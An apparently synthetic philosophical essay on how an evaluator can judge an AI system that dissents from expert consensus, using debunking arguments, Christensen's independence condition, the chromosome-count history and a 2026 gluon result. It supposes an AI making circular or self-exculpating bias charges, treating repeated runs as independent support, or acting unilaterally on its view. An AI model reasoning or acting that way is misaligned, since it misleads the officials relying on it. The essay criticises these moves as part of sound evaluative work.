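# Requiring a dissenting AI to explain why human consensus went wrong

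## What is being asked of an AI that disagrees with the experts

AI systems sometimes answer technical questions in ways that contradict what almost all the specialists in a field believe. One proposed test of such an answer is to make the system explain what bias, missing information or motivated reasoning led so many trained people to the wrong conclusion. Philosophers have long used explanations of this kind, mainly to argue against moral and religious beliefs.

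Suppose a food-safety agency asks an AI system to review the research on confectionery, and the system concludes that the kind of chocolate in most candy bars causes schizophrenia. The agency surveys the relevant specialists, and 97 percent reject the claim. The official who has to decide what to do next trained in public administration and cannot tell whether the system's statistical argument is sound, or whether the specialists' replies to it are.

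Frances's *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?* uses two cases close to this one. In the first, a dietician who has investigated carefully comes to believe the same thing about chocolate, then learns that 71 percent of his colleagues disagree and 18 percent agree. In the second, a climate scientist who denies global warming learns that about 97 percent of his colleagues accept it. Frances asks whether they can reasonably keep their beliefs. The official's problem is different because she is the evaluator, the person or body that must decide what to make of someone else's dissent.

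An AI system dissents when it claims that a consensus is false or unsupported. A consensus is wide, though not necessarily complete, agreement among people with relevant expertise. Philosophers dispute whether the agreement must be complete. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller describes the view that a single dissenting expert is enough to break a consensus, but rejects it because someone will always dissent in a large enough community. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but there is still a consensus that it does, because scientific institutions support that view and the deniers are marginal.

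### Three different requests

The official could ask the system for its first-order case, the evidence and argument directly about chocolate and schizophrenia, including the population studies, the doses, and the proposed biological mechanism. She could ask how the system reached its view, including which papers it retrieved and how it got from them to its answer. Or she could ask for an error explanation, an account of what caused the specialists to hold a belief the system considers mistaken. For example, the big studies may have lumped all chocolate together, or candy makers may have paid for most of them.

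The proposed requirement covers only the error explanation, meaning the account of why the experts went wrong. It is easy to confuse with the other two requests, but a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to another. A system could have a strong first-order case but no explanation of why the specialists missed it, or it could give a convincing account of how industry money influenced the field while its own statistics are wrong.

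### How a debunking argument works

An error explanation does its work inside a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief lacks support because what caused it does not track the truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduced the form to two premises and a conclusion:

- Causal premise: X explains S's belief that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an "off-track" process, one that does not track the truth.
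- Conclusion: S's belief that p is unjustified.

The second line, more plainly called the "unreliability premise", is the claim that X would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

Kahane's everyday example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does. Say the son has resigned from his job, and she tells a doubtful friend that he made the right decision. The friend's causal premise is that her affection, not anything she knows about the job, produced this belief. The friend's unreliability premise is that her affection would have produced the same praise if her son had stayed. The friend has separate evidence for each premise. She has never asked what the job involved, and last year, when her son turned down another offer, she praised him just as warmly for staying. If both premises hold, her approval gives the friend no information about whether resigning was wise.

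It does not follow that resigning was a mistake. Kahane insists that a debunking argument can show only that someone is not justified in believing p. It cannot show that p is false or justify anyone in believing the opposite. Even a perfect explanation of the specialists' error would therefore only give the official reason to disregard their opinion. The claim about chocolate would still need first-order support.

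The causal premise is also harder to establish than it seems, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with truth. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics with more musical talent, and that is no reason to doubt relativity. An off-track cause undermines a belief only if it rules out a truth-tracking one. Kahane's other example is a medical conjecture that a painful skin disease, said to cause self-loathing, shaped Karl Marx's views on alienation. Even if the disease started the belief, Marx might later have looked for good reasons, found them, and kept the belief because of them. Specialists might do the same, so an explanation that shows a dietician entered the field on a confectioner's scholarship also has to account for the studies she would cite today.

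This makes scientists' beliefs harder to debunk than the moral intuitions that Kahane mostly has in view. According to him, a belief's origin matters most where people have run out of reasons, and specialists on diet have plenty. But the official cannot weigh those reasons, so she is relying on the specialists' agreement. A narrower point from Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, is more useful to her. Parfit held that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude leaves open whether the attitude is justified, and undermines only the argument that it must be justified because everyone has it. Kahane finds this too weak as a general account, but it matters to the official because her own argument rests on agreement.

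Kahane notes that debunking can also be used against either side of a disagreement. The AI system's conclusion has causes too, including its training data and the wording of the question. An official who accepts that money explains the dieticians' opinion should want to know what explains the system's conclusion.

Some writers call an error explanation an "error theory". In philosophy, that phrase usually refers to a thesis J. L. Mackie defended in 1977, that moral judgments are false because they claim to describe objective values and no such values exist. An error explanation is an account of how particular people came to hold a particular belief, on any subject, and giving one doesn't require accepting Mackie's view of morality.

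### Bias, missing information and motivated reasoning

An imaginary case from Miller helps to separate these. All the specialists agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Population studies and laboratory studies of several types seem to support them. Tobacco companies, however, paid for every one of the studies, and Miller concludes that there is still a good chance that the specialists are wrong. Several different things could have gone wrong:

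- **Missing information.** The companies left the unfavorable results in a drawer. The specialists reasoned well from the evidence they had, and the evidence was incomplete.
- **Bias.** Something pushed the specialists' judgment toward one answer, away from what the available evidence supported. They might, out of habit, have demanded stronger proof from studies that found harm than from studies that found none.
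- **Motivated reasoning.** This is the kind of bias that comes from what a person wants to be true. The specialists' next grant depended on the companies, and they read doubtful results accordingly. Kahane speaks of "motivated cognition" and lists self-interest, vanity and pessimism among its sources.

Bias can arise without wishful thinking or even faulty reasoning. Kahane cites an error explanation by the philosopher Tim Mulgan, who attributes a consensus in his own field partly to a selection effect. Philosophers widely agree that Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that could give a person any experience they wanted, refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates find the example unconvincing. Mulgan argues that few of these students go to graduate school and even fewer become professional philosophers, so the profession's agreement partly reflects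 who stayed.

Missing information fits Kahane's schema less neatly than the others. Specialists who didn't know that unfavorable results had been hidden were justified in their belief until those results came out. The unreliability premise is still useful, because without those results the published record would have looked reassuring whether or not smoke was harmful.

Frances lists five explanations a person may give for being in a small minority. One is that the others lack or have misjudged decisive evidence, and another is that some prejudice or selection effect has distorted the field. Both count as error explanations. A dissenter may also claim to be a better judge than nearly all the specialists. An AI system that has processed more papers than any person could read might make that claim more plausibly than most, but superior ability alone does not explain why the specialists believe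 what they do. The AI also has to identify something specific they missed or misread.

With the remaining two items on Frances's list, the dissenter denies the consensus instead of explaining it. The dissenter claims either that the very best specialists are on their side or that most of those who seem to disagree do not really disagree. This reply is not always evasive. Miller cites work showing that expert bodies sometimes hide internal disagreement to protect their reputation or the public's trust. An evaluator who gets this reply should establish whether the consensus exists before asking what went wrong with it.

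### Why ask for an explanation at all

The obvious explanation for a consensus among experts is that they agree because they know the answer, which we can call the knowledge hypothesis. Aviezer Tucker defended it for large, varied and uncoerced groups, and Miller reaches it by elimination. A group may also agree because it has some aim other than truth, because it reached the right answer by luck, or because something has systematically misled it. If an inquirer can rule those out, knowledge is the best explanation. Anyone who claims that the experts are wrong rejects that explanation and therefore owes another.

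The official also has a practical reason to ask for an error explanation. She cannot check a regression, but she can find out who paid for a study, whether the researchers all trained in the same few departments, and whether anybody withheld data. Miller makes this point in favor of accounts that judge a consensus by its social features, which a layperson can assess more easily than the science. An error explanation turns part of the dispute into questions she can investigate herself.

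The larger the majority, the more a dissenter has to explain. Frances considers a survey in which 99 percent of thousands of specialists are highly confident that a claim is false. In most real circumstances, he argues, the dissenter should then give up both the claim and the explanation of why the experts are wrong, because no realistic bias or selection effect is strong enough to produce that result. He also warns that an explanation can make a dissenter comfortable without making the dissent reasonable. His example is a man who hears a bump on a stormy night and decides, without good grounds, that an intruder is either upstairs or downstairs. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and concludes that the intruder is downstairs. His conclusion follows logically but is unwarranted, because he had no good grounds for believing there was an intruder. An AI that reasons correctly from a baseless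 story about corrupt dieticians also reaches an unwarranted conclusion.

Anyone who wants to impose this requirement should consider three objections. First, a fluent writer can produce a plausible explanation of how almost any consensus went wrong, even a correct one. Second, the explanation can be circular, when the only evidence of the experts' bias is that they reject the dissenter's conclusion. Third, some correct dissenters have no explanation to give, because finding a mistake does not always reveal why other people made it.

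Because error explanations may be easy to produce, the evaluator can also ask the AI to explain the error in a control consensus, a well-established belief known to be right. If its explanation of why geologists wrongly believe in continental drift is as persuasive as its explanation of why dieticians are wrong, persuasiveness is weak evidence for the dissent. The independence condition guards against circularity by requiring that the grounds for discounting the experts not rest on the reasoning that led to the dissent. Both checks bear on the explanation's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the dissent is right than if it is wrong. If the AI would have produced an equally good explanation in either case, the ratio is one, and the explanation should not change the official's mind at all.

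### What developers tell their models

Developers' published rules already permit dissent. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Anthropic wants Claude to be only as confident in a claim as the evidence and argument warrant, even where that puts it at odds with a government agency or an official scientific body. Claude should also "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and Anthropic counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. But because Claude talks with a great many people at once, Anthropic wants it to be wary of promoting its own views and to help people reason for themselves.

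Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is much more conservative about action than about opinion. Claude should keep "a strong prior towards conventional, expected behavior" and should prefer raising concerns or declining a task to acting alone. Anthropic's reasons include that Claude is limited in what it can verify and that a plausible chain of reasoning can end in a harmful conclusion. Claude may therefore tell the official that the dieticians are wrong, but it should not cancel the agency's chocolate orders on its own.

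These rules cover two of the three requests. Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence and giving well-reasoned arguments, which amounts to a standard for the first-order case. It should not lie about its own reasoning, and Anthropic wants the reasoning it shows to be the reasoning that drives its behavior, which is a standard for the account of how it reached its view. The honesty section does not require Claude to explain the experts' error, and a first-order case alone could count as "good reason" to disagree. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match these rules.

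OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists "Seek the truth together" among the main principles of the February 2025 edition. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* lists rules from that edition titled "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Those titles concern fairness between viewpoints, not the causes of expert error. OpenAI revises the document, so evaluators should check the current edition before relying on a rule.

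An evaluator who wants an error explanation should therefore ask for one explicitly. The official could ask the system two questions that match Kahane's premises: what caused the specialists to believe that this chocolate is safe, and would that cause have led them to believe it whether or not it was true?

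## What an explanation of expert error has to contain

An AI system could answer both questions with just "industry money, and yes it would", leaving the official nothing to check, so she needs to decide beforehand what a full answer must contain.

### Frances's five explanations

Frances labels the explanations on his list E1 to E5. P stands for the minority claim.

- E1: The dissenter has conclusive evidence for P. Most of the other specialists lack it, have misjudged it, or have had to weigh it against misleading evidence on the other side.
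- E2 and E3: There is no real consensus against P, either because the very best specialists mostly accept it (E2) or because most of its apparent opponents do not really reject it (E3).
- E4: A prejudice, selection effect, bias or similar problem pervades the field and has pulled its judgment of P far from what the widely available evidence supports.
- E5: On P, the dissenter is a better judge than almost all the specialists who disagree, because of crucial evidence or a better reading of the shared evidence.

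Only E1, E4 and E5 can explain an error. E4 refers to widely available evidence, so a trial that a candy maker hid falls under E1, and one that the dieticians read and dismissed falls under E4. The official would look for the hidden trial in the company's files and for the dismissed one in the dieticians' reviews.

In E5, unlike E1, the dissenter does not claim conclusive evidence. Frances thinks he might know more than someone else about whether Willie Mays was a better baseball player than Ralph Kiner, yet have no conclusive evidence. An AI system may be in the same position, but an evaluator would then have nothing to look up. The risk with E1 is that the specialists have key evidence the dissenter lacks, and Frances asks why the dissenter thinks they don't. A system that has read every published paper on chocolate may still know nothing of what dieticians have learned from patients or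 unpublished trials.

### Misled experts and experts who only appear to agree

Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, distinguishes two ways a consensus can fall short of knowledge. In one, which he calls "epistemic misfortune", the experts are justified in their view, or seem to be, but something systematically misleads them. The available evidence may point to the wrong conclusion, the experts may share a prejudice, or different biases may push different people toward the same falsehood. Experts in this position have little or no chance of correcting themselves, so many ordinary biases, which experts sometimes notice on reflection and correct for, do not qualify.

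In a "non-cognitive consensus," experts adopt a common position that they know falls short of knowledge. Miller's example is a 1956 report by the U.S. National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. Leading geneticists drafted it as a consensus statement, although they disagreed deeply about how much radiation was safe. They worried that physicists would claim the subject unless geneticists presented a united front, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

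An AI system should say which of these it is alleging, because the evidence for them differs. Misled experts say the same thing in private as in public, whereas experts who are masking a disagreement should reveal it in their letters, drafts and minutes. A system that proves a consensus is non-cognitive has also established the unreliability premise, since Miller defines such a consensus as one that people would probably form whether or not the view was true.

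Miller also treats a consensus as something a group jointly accepts, which does not require each member to believe it. An academy's report can therefore reflect what the group accepts, while an anonymous survey reflects what its members believe. If the official's 97 percent came from an anonymous survey, pressure to present a united front is a poor explanation of it. If it came from a statement that a professional society asked its members to sign, that pressure could explain most of the agreement.

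### Six causes and the records they leave

For someone checking an explanation, it is most useful to sort causes by where to look for them. The table uses the chocolate case throughout.

| Cause | Example | Record it would leave | How checkable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | A candy maker withheld a trial | Registered trials without published results, company documents, data that surfaced later | Easy if a registry or archive exists, close to impossible if nobody recorded what is missing |
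| Faulty instrument or method | Diet questionnaires lumped all chocolate together | Methods sections, old samples, results that change when the method does | Good, but usually takes a specialist and new measurements |
| Unexamined shared assumption | Every study assumed that harm would appear within a year | The same step, without any defense of it, in textbooks and papers | Good, for anyone able to follow the step |
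| Selection into the field | Students who suspect chocolate do not become dieticians | Differences of opinion between students, people who left and people who stayed | Moderate, because few people survey those who left |
| Copying among experts | Forty reviews all rely on one early trial | Citations that lead back to one source, repeated slips | Good, even for an outsider |
| Incentives and motivated reasoning | Research grants depend on candy makers | Contracts, funding disclosures, conclusions that vary with the funder | Easy for the incentive, hard for its effect |

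The official can find the grants in an afternoon. To show that they changed anyone's conclusion, she would have to compare dieticians who took the money with similar dieticians who did not, and even then the companies might have picked people who already agreed with them. Because the money is easy to find, an AI system can fill an answer with true facts about funding and never address what the funding did.

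Copying can turn one laboratory's mistake into the opinion of a whole profession, but somebody has to make the mistake first. An explanation that includes only copying is therefore incomplete, and so is one that includes only a bad questionnaire and leaves out why so many people trusted the results.

### The parts of a complete answer

The official should ask for six things. "Experts are biased" is the most common short answer, and it supplies none of them.

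1. What was the cause? The system should name an event, a practice or a fact about the field that somebody else could confirm. "Biased" describes the outcome, a judgment that departs from the evidence, and leaves out whatever pushed it there.
2. How did the cause produce this belief? If the questionnaires lumped all chocolate together, a harm confined to the candy-bar kind could disappear into the average, and dieticians would see no effect. Bias with no further description could just as well have made dieticians too afraid of chocolate.
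3. Which experts should it have affected, and which not? Dieticians who relied on those questionnaires should reject the claim. Any who worked from shop receipts, which list the product, should be less sure. If the charge is that experts in general are biased, no pattern of opinion among them could count against it.
4. Why did nobody correct it? Researchers can make a name by overturning an accepted result, so an error that lasts needs a reason. Perhaps every later study reused the old questionnaire in order to compare its results with earlier ones. A bare charge of bias leaves it a mystery why rival laboratories and younger dieticians all had the same one.
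5. Why does the AI system escape it? The system learned about diet largely from what dieticians wrote. If their data were bad, it needs other data. If their reasoning was bad, it should show the step where its own reasoning departs from theirs. A system that absorbed the writings of biased experts has, on the face of it, absorbed the bias.
6. What else should be true if the explanation is right? The same questionnaires should have hidden other effects confined to one kind of a food, such as one kind of cheese. Nothing definite follows from "experts are biased", so there is nothing to go and look for.

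### The human chromosome count

For about three decades, biologists believed that human cells contain 48 chromosomes. In *The Chromosome Number of Man*, the plant cytologists Tjio and Levan (1956) reported 46 chromosomes in all but 4 of 265 dividing lung cells from four embryos. Suppose an AI system had claimed that year that the number was 46, and an evaluator had asked it to explain how so many competent people had miscounted.

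The first cause was a faulty method. Kevles (1985), in *Human Chromosomes*, describes how Theophilus Painter, the Texas zoologist who made 48 the standard figure in the early 1920s, worked with thin slices of testis tissue. The blade often cut one nucleus into two or three pieces. Cytologists added up the chromosomes in successive slices, so a chromosome cut in half might count twice. The chromosomes also overlapped, and it was hard to tell a single bent one from two straight ones.

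That explains why the counts were unreliable but not why they settled on 48, since double counting raises the total and overlap lowers it. The second cause was expectation, which spread the number from one laboratory to the next. Painter's figure matched the 48 that the Belgian cytologist Hans de Winiwarter had reported for women in 1912. Later cytologists looked for 48 and interpreted doubtful shapes to fit. *Counting Things and People* (Martin and Lynch, 2009) quotes Painter on a drawing that showed fifty chromosomes, where he explained the excess by saying the knife had cut some of them in two. He may have been right about that cell, but the same correction applied to a count of 48 could have given 46. *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015) reports that Painter noted in 1923 that his best cells showed only 46. Why he still chose 48 is only partly explained.

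If this account is right, people who counted crowded chromosomes and expected 48 should have gone wrong, and better technique should have helped only when it left little to interpret. Tao-Chiuh Hsu's work in Texas fits this. By 1952 he was growing cells in culture and had found by accident that a diluted salt solution swells them and spreads the chromosomes apart. Yet *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* records that he reported 48 in all four of his skin cells and in 91 of 124 spleen cells, and 46 in only 11 spleen cells. Kevles quotes Hsu as later recalling, "I had difficulty in getting the count to equal 48." Tjio and Levan added colchicine, a drug that halts cell division midway, and squashed the cells flat instead of slicing them, so that the chromosomes lay separately in one plane.

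The error lasted partly because researchers distrusted counts that disagreed with it. Ferguson-Smith estimates that forty or more studies confirmed 48. A group studying embryonic liver repeatedly counted 46 and suspended the work because they could not find all 48. Tjio and Levan learned of this only after reaching their own conclusion. In London in 1955, the physician Paul Polani and a colleague counted 45 chromosomes in one sample and mistrusted the result, partly because it did not fit with 48. An evaluator who counted published papers would have seen the forty or more confirmations but neither of these conflicting counts.

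The fifth part of the form, why the dissenters escaped, is the hardest to fill in. Shortly before, Levan himself had analyzed a cultured cell with 48 chromosomes and taken that for the normal number. He and Tjio also set aside results that did not fit, much as Painter had. They left out cells with low counts because those cells looked damaged, and they suggested that the few counts of 47 and 48 came from stray chromosomes pressed in during squashing. Martin and Lynch warn that when it is unclear which chromosomes belong to a cell, a count can conform to an expected 46 as easily as to an expected 48. In Tjio and Levan's favor, they had expected 48 themselves and were surprised by the result. They had also squashed many cells one at a time under the microscope, watching to make sure no chromosome escaped.

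If the explanation is right, pictures that earlier workers had published as evidence of 48 chromosomes should show 46 when re-examined. Tjio and Levan thought that an excellent photograph by Hsu and many older ones agreed better with 46, although by then they had a reason to see 46. They also wanted a count from the cells that produce sperm before generalizing from lung tissue. Charles Ford and John Hamerton, in England, soon confirmed 46 in fresh testicular tissue. That was strong evidence for the number, but it left open why anyone had counted 48. *Counting human chromosomes before 1960* (2021) adds a detail that fits the part played by expectation. Researchers kept getting 48 with the new techniques until they had learned to read the new images, and then agreed on 46 within a few years, virtually without dissent.

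Historians pieced most of this together decades later. Tjio and Levan's paper has a few sentences on how difficult the older methods were, the remark about photographs, and the news that the liver study had been abandoned. An evaluator in 1956 could have had a definite cause and some leads, but not a complete explanation.

### A gluon amplitude in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* publicized a case that at first looks like an AI system overturning the textbooks. The result concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, plus or minus. Textbook arguments gave a "tree level" amplitude (one calculated from the simplest diagrams, those without quantum loops)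 of zero when one gluon is minus and all the rest are plus. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amplitude is not zero for some special momenta.

The usual argument for *n* gluons starts with their polarization vectors, which describe each gluon's spin orientation. In every term of the amplitude, each of these vectors must be multiplied either by another polarization vector or by a momentum. To write the vectors down, a physicist picks a "reference spinor", a two-component quantity that drops out of the final answer, so she can pick whichever makes the calculation easiest. If she picks the spinor of the minus gluon, the product of any two polarization vectors is zero. Each of the *n* vectors must then be multiplied by a momentum, but a tree diagram supplies at most *n* − 2 momenta, so every term is zero and the amplitude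 vanishes.

The problem is the choice of spinor. Call the minus gluon 1 and any plus gluon *a*. The convenient choice puts ⟨1*a*⟩ in the denominator of gluon *a*'s polarization vector, and ⟨1*a*⟩ is zero when the two gluons' spinors are proportional. That does not happen for generic momenta, meaning momenta without any special alignment. Guevara and colleagues look at the "half-collinear" case, in which all such quantities are zero, so the convenient choice means dividing by zero and the proof fails. This shows only that the proof does not cover that case. They had to calculate the amplitude separately to show that it is not zero there.

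So the cause was a shared assumption that the momenta are generic, which led people to apply a result that holds for almost all momenta to all of them. This should have misled anyone who relied on the general proof, but not those who reached the special momenta by another route, as some had. Physicists already knew that the three-gluon amplitude is nonzero at exactly those momenta, and Edward Witten had found in 2004 that amplitudes of this type are concentrated at a point in twistor space, an alternative mathematical setting. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, told OpenAI that he had first run into these processes about fifteen years earlier.

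The gap probably lasted because a quantity that equals zero seems to need no further study, so physicists largely set it aside. Experiments could not help either, because the nonzero amplitudes exist only for complex momenta or in "Klein space", which has two dimensions of time and two of space. Even physicists who suspected something faced unwieldy sums, such as the general expression for six gluons, which has 32 terms.

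The strength of the consensus is also uncertain. OpenAI writes that many physicists expected the interaction not to occur, while the preprint uses the phrase "often presumed to vanish". A careful textbook author who wrote "for generic momenta" made no mistake. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), which appeared in August, still derives the usual result, says that the amplitudes "generically vanish", and mentions the half-collinear exception. An AI system that reported this case as "physicists were wrong about gluons" would claim too much.

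The explanation also implied that the usual argument for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, should have the same gap, because it depends on a similar choice of spinor. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) reports that it does. This is weaker support than an outside test, because OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) lists Guevara and Lupsasca among its authors too, and the February announcement had already mentioned the extension. The gluon result may also settle an older puzzle. In a simplified version of the theory, tree diagrams should reproduce the very rich classical solutions, but physicists had thought the diagrams gave almost nothing. Guevara and colleagues suggest that the missing amplitudes could account for the difference.

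The dissent came from people. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), three of the authors, Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger, already thought these amplitudes could exist. Guevara had worked out a very complicated expression for them, which an earlier version of ChatGPT had failed to simplify. The authors then calculated the cases up to six gluons by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro found much shorter forms for one special region, in which a single minus gluon decays into plus gluons, and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. In that region the amplitude, with some standard factors removed, is a product of *n* − 2 terms that each equal 1, −1 or 0. An internal OpenAI model reached the same formula and proved it after about 12 hours. The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand.

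Lupsasca, who works for OpenAI, told the Harvard Gazette that this was the first significant discovery in theoretical physics made by an AI. Even if that is true of the formula, the models did not have to reject the textbook argument, because the physicists gave them a problem to which it no longer applied. Neither the preprint nor OpenAI's announcement credits a model with finding the gap in the proof, so the physicists most likely worked out for themselves why the experts had been wrong.

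## Ruling out explanations that assume the AI is right

Before checking an error explanation against any records, the official should ask whether it would persuade only someone who already believed the system. Suppose the system argues that the data plainly show this chocolate causes schizophrenia, that the dieticians have seen the data and know how to read them, and that only bias can explain their disagreement. Its only reason for alleging bias is its claim about the chocolate, and she asked for an explanation because she could not judge that claim.

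### The independence condition

Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, describes a listener at a high-school music contest who feels sure that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to her says the opposite, and then she learns that he is Aksel's father. She can keep her opinion almost unchanged, because parents tend to overrate their children. In Christensen's second example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. The first friend cannot argue that the other must have slipped because the answer is $43, since the disagreement puts that calculation in doubt.

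Both replies rely on the listener's belief about parents, which could be wrong. But the father's opinion gives her no new reason to doubt that belief, only a reason to doubt her ear for music. Christensen states the rule behind this, the independence condition, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011): a person should assess an opponent's credentials "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief".

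The rule still lets people use facts about how they reasoned. Suppose the first friend worked out the bill on paper, checked it several times with a calculator, and felt alert throughout. The other friend claims to have done the same and still says $45. Two people this careful almost never disagree, so one of them is probably joking, lying or badly confused. The first friend can rule out most of these possibilities for herself but not for the other friend, so she may stay confident. Her argument doesn't rely on her answer of $43, and Christensen points out that she could have made it before seeing the bill.

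The official can test an explanation by asking whether someone who had never looked at the evidence on chocolate and schizophrenia could have written it. Such a person could have written "candy makers paid for most of the studies", but not "dieticians ignore overwhelming evidence".

An AI system might argue, like the careful friend, that its own code ran without errors and that it cannot vouch for the dieticians. Christensen, following the philosopher Maja Spener, explains why this argument rarely works against a group. If ten professors were on each side of a question, a professor using it would have to believe that all ten opponents were confused or insincere and that none of her nine allies was. It is even harder to believe that 97 percent of a profession is confused or insincere.

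### When the evidence really is overwhelming

Some philosophers think the independence condition is too strict. If a friend insists that two plus two is five, it seems reasonable to conclude from that alone that something is wrong with the friend. Peter van Inwagen says that some members of the Flat Earth Society are clever, sincere and familiar with the photographs from space, and he concludes that they are "intellectually perverse". He bases this conclusion on the strength of the evidence, without studying their psychology.

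Christensen treats the arithmetic case like the carefully checked bill. His answer is different for people who reject the ordinary standards of evidence, such as Americans who deny human evolution on religious grounds. He suspects that religious attachment distorts their reasoning, but he doubts that he can use this against them, because they would dispute it too. He does not need to, because under his rule, people should move toward their opponents' view only when they have strong independent reason to think those opponents are likely to be right, and he has no such reason here.

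That answer does not help the AI system, because it and the dieticians accept the same kinds of evidence and the official has good independent reasons to respect the dieticians. The system cannot remove those reasons by disputing the whole field, because the official keeps them however many of the dieticians' findings it rejects. Christensen accepts that as a disagreement widens, the two sides share less neutral ground and are under less pressure to give way, but the official is not a party to this dispute.

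A very wide dispute should even count against the system. Christensen imagines that 99 percent of almanacs are 98 percent accurate and the rest are 1 percent accurate, and that a reader has excellent evidence that hers is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts hers on one fact, she should become much less sure of that fact. But if the two books disagree on seventeen unrelated facts in a row, one of them is almost certainly junk, probably the stranger's. The official has more independent evidence for the dieticians than for the system, so she should suspect the system if it rejected seventeen unrelated findings.

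The condition remains controversial. Errol Lord titled his critique *From Independence to Conciliationism: An Obituary*. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives counterexamples to the condition and endorses a revised version that avoids them. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin (2025) reports that philosophers have responded mostly negatively to the wider view that disagreement should often make people much less confident.

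The official can adopt the condition without settling this debate. Christensen's critics defend people who really have overwhelming evidence, and the official cannot tell whether the system does. If she credits the system for its first-order case, and again for an explanation derived from that case, she counts the same evidence twice.

The system might also reach the same conclusion ten times and present the last nine runs as independent support. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, notes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" can mean either one particular run through an argument or that type of argument. The official should choose the second reading, because a flaw in the system's method would probably affect all ten runs.

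### Four ways to conclude that an opponent is biased

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) examines four ways of arguing that an opponent is biased. He uses "biased" to mean tending to judge some question unreliably. He writes mainly about disagreements between equals but says his proposals also bear on other kinds.

He calls the first route "dogmatic dismissal". It has four premises:

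1. My view is correct.
2. If my view is correct, my opponent is mistaken.
3. The mistake does not come from missing evidence, low ability or a momentary slip.
4. A mistake with none of those causes probably comes from bias.

The AI system used this argument at the start of this section. Ballantyne rejects it because it works equally well against any opponent, including one who obviously knows more, so nobody who used it would ever have to change their mind. Its first premise also violates the independence condition.

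In the second route, "unresponsiveness to compelling evidence", the dissenter claims that a body of evidence rationally requires a certain belief, that the opponent has the evidence but not the belief, and that bias best explains why. Van Inwagen argues this way about the Flat Earth Society. Ballantyne thinks the argument sometimes succeeds, but rarely in the disagreements people care about, because the evidence in them is seldom that strong.

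A charge of bias is especially hard to use against a consensus. If 97 percent of the trained people who have seen the evidence are unconvinced, that is a reason to doubt that the evidence is compelling. An AI system could get around this by offering evidence that an outsider can check, such as a proof that another program verifies line by line. The official could then confirm that the evidence is compelling without trusting the system. She would still need to know whether the specialists had seen it. In the gluon case, a physicist who had never considered the special momenta was not resisting a proof, so a charge of bias would have failed.

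The third route, "biasing-factor attribution", is the one the listener took with Aksel's father. Its premises are that some factor tends to bias judgments on the question, that the factor is present in the opponent, and that the dissenter knows of nothing that counteracts it. Ballantyne adds the last premise because of a variation on the story in which Aksel's father judges music contests professionally and has special training in avoiding favoritism toward his own students. The listener can then no longer infer that he is biased, even though he is still Aksel's father.

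A dissenter can satisfy that premise just by never looking for a counteracting factor, so Ballantyne suggests a fourth premise, that the dissenter has searched adequately for such a factor. He doubts that people usually do, because someone who already suspects an opponent tends to look for signs of bias.

The official should steer the system toward this route because it can meet the independence condition. If the system says that candy makers' money biased the dieticians, she should ask for evidence that such money changes conclusions in nutrition research and that these dieticians took it. She should also ask what might have protected them from bias, such as publishing their analysis plans before collecting data, or having statisticians with no ties to the companies run the numbers without knowing who had eaten the chocolate. The system should list the safeguards it looked for and say where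 it looked, because the argument is incomplete if it only lists grants.

Explaining a disagreement by bias can go wrong in two other ways. People's theories about what biases others are often rough, and Ballantyne cites experiments in which people expected others to be more biased than those others actually were. Observers also tend to blame a person's character for what the situation caused. They see a cyclist crash and call him reckless, when he may have been a good rider who was late for an appointment. Similarly, a dietician who never studied candy bars separately may have been protecting a sponsor, or may have had only an old questionnaire to work with.

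Ballantyne calls the last route "self-exculpation". The dissenter argues that bias has led one side into error, claims to be unbiased, and concludes that the other side is wrong. His example is the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who writes that he has more self-knowledge than many academics and can therefore partly discount their disagreement. Fumerton concedes that he risks "sounding like a bit of a jerk". An AI system could easily make the same argument, since it has no career to protect and no personal tastes to bias it.

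The argument needs support for both premises. The dissenter has to show that bias explains the disagreement better than a difference in evidence or a simple mistake does. Ballantyne grants this for the sake of argument and concentrates on the dissenter's claim to be unbiased.

### The bias blind spot

Ballantyne's main reason for doubting that claim is the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross gave participants short descriptions of common biases and asked how susceptible they and others were to each. Participants rated themselves as less susceptible than the average American or the average classmate.

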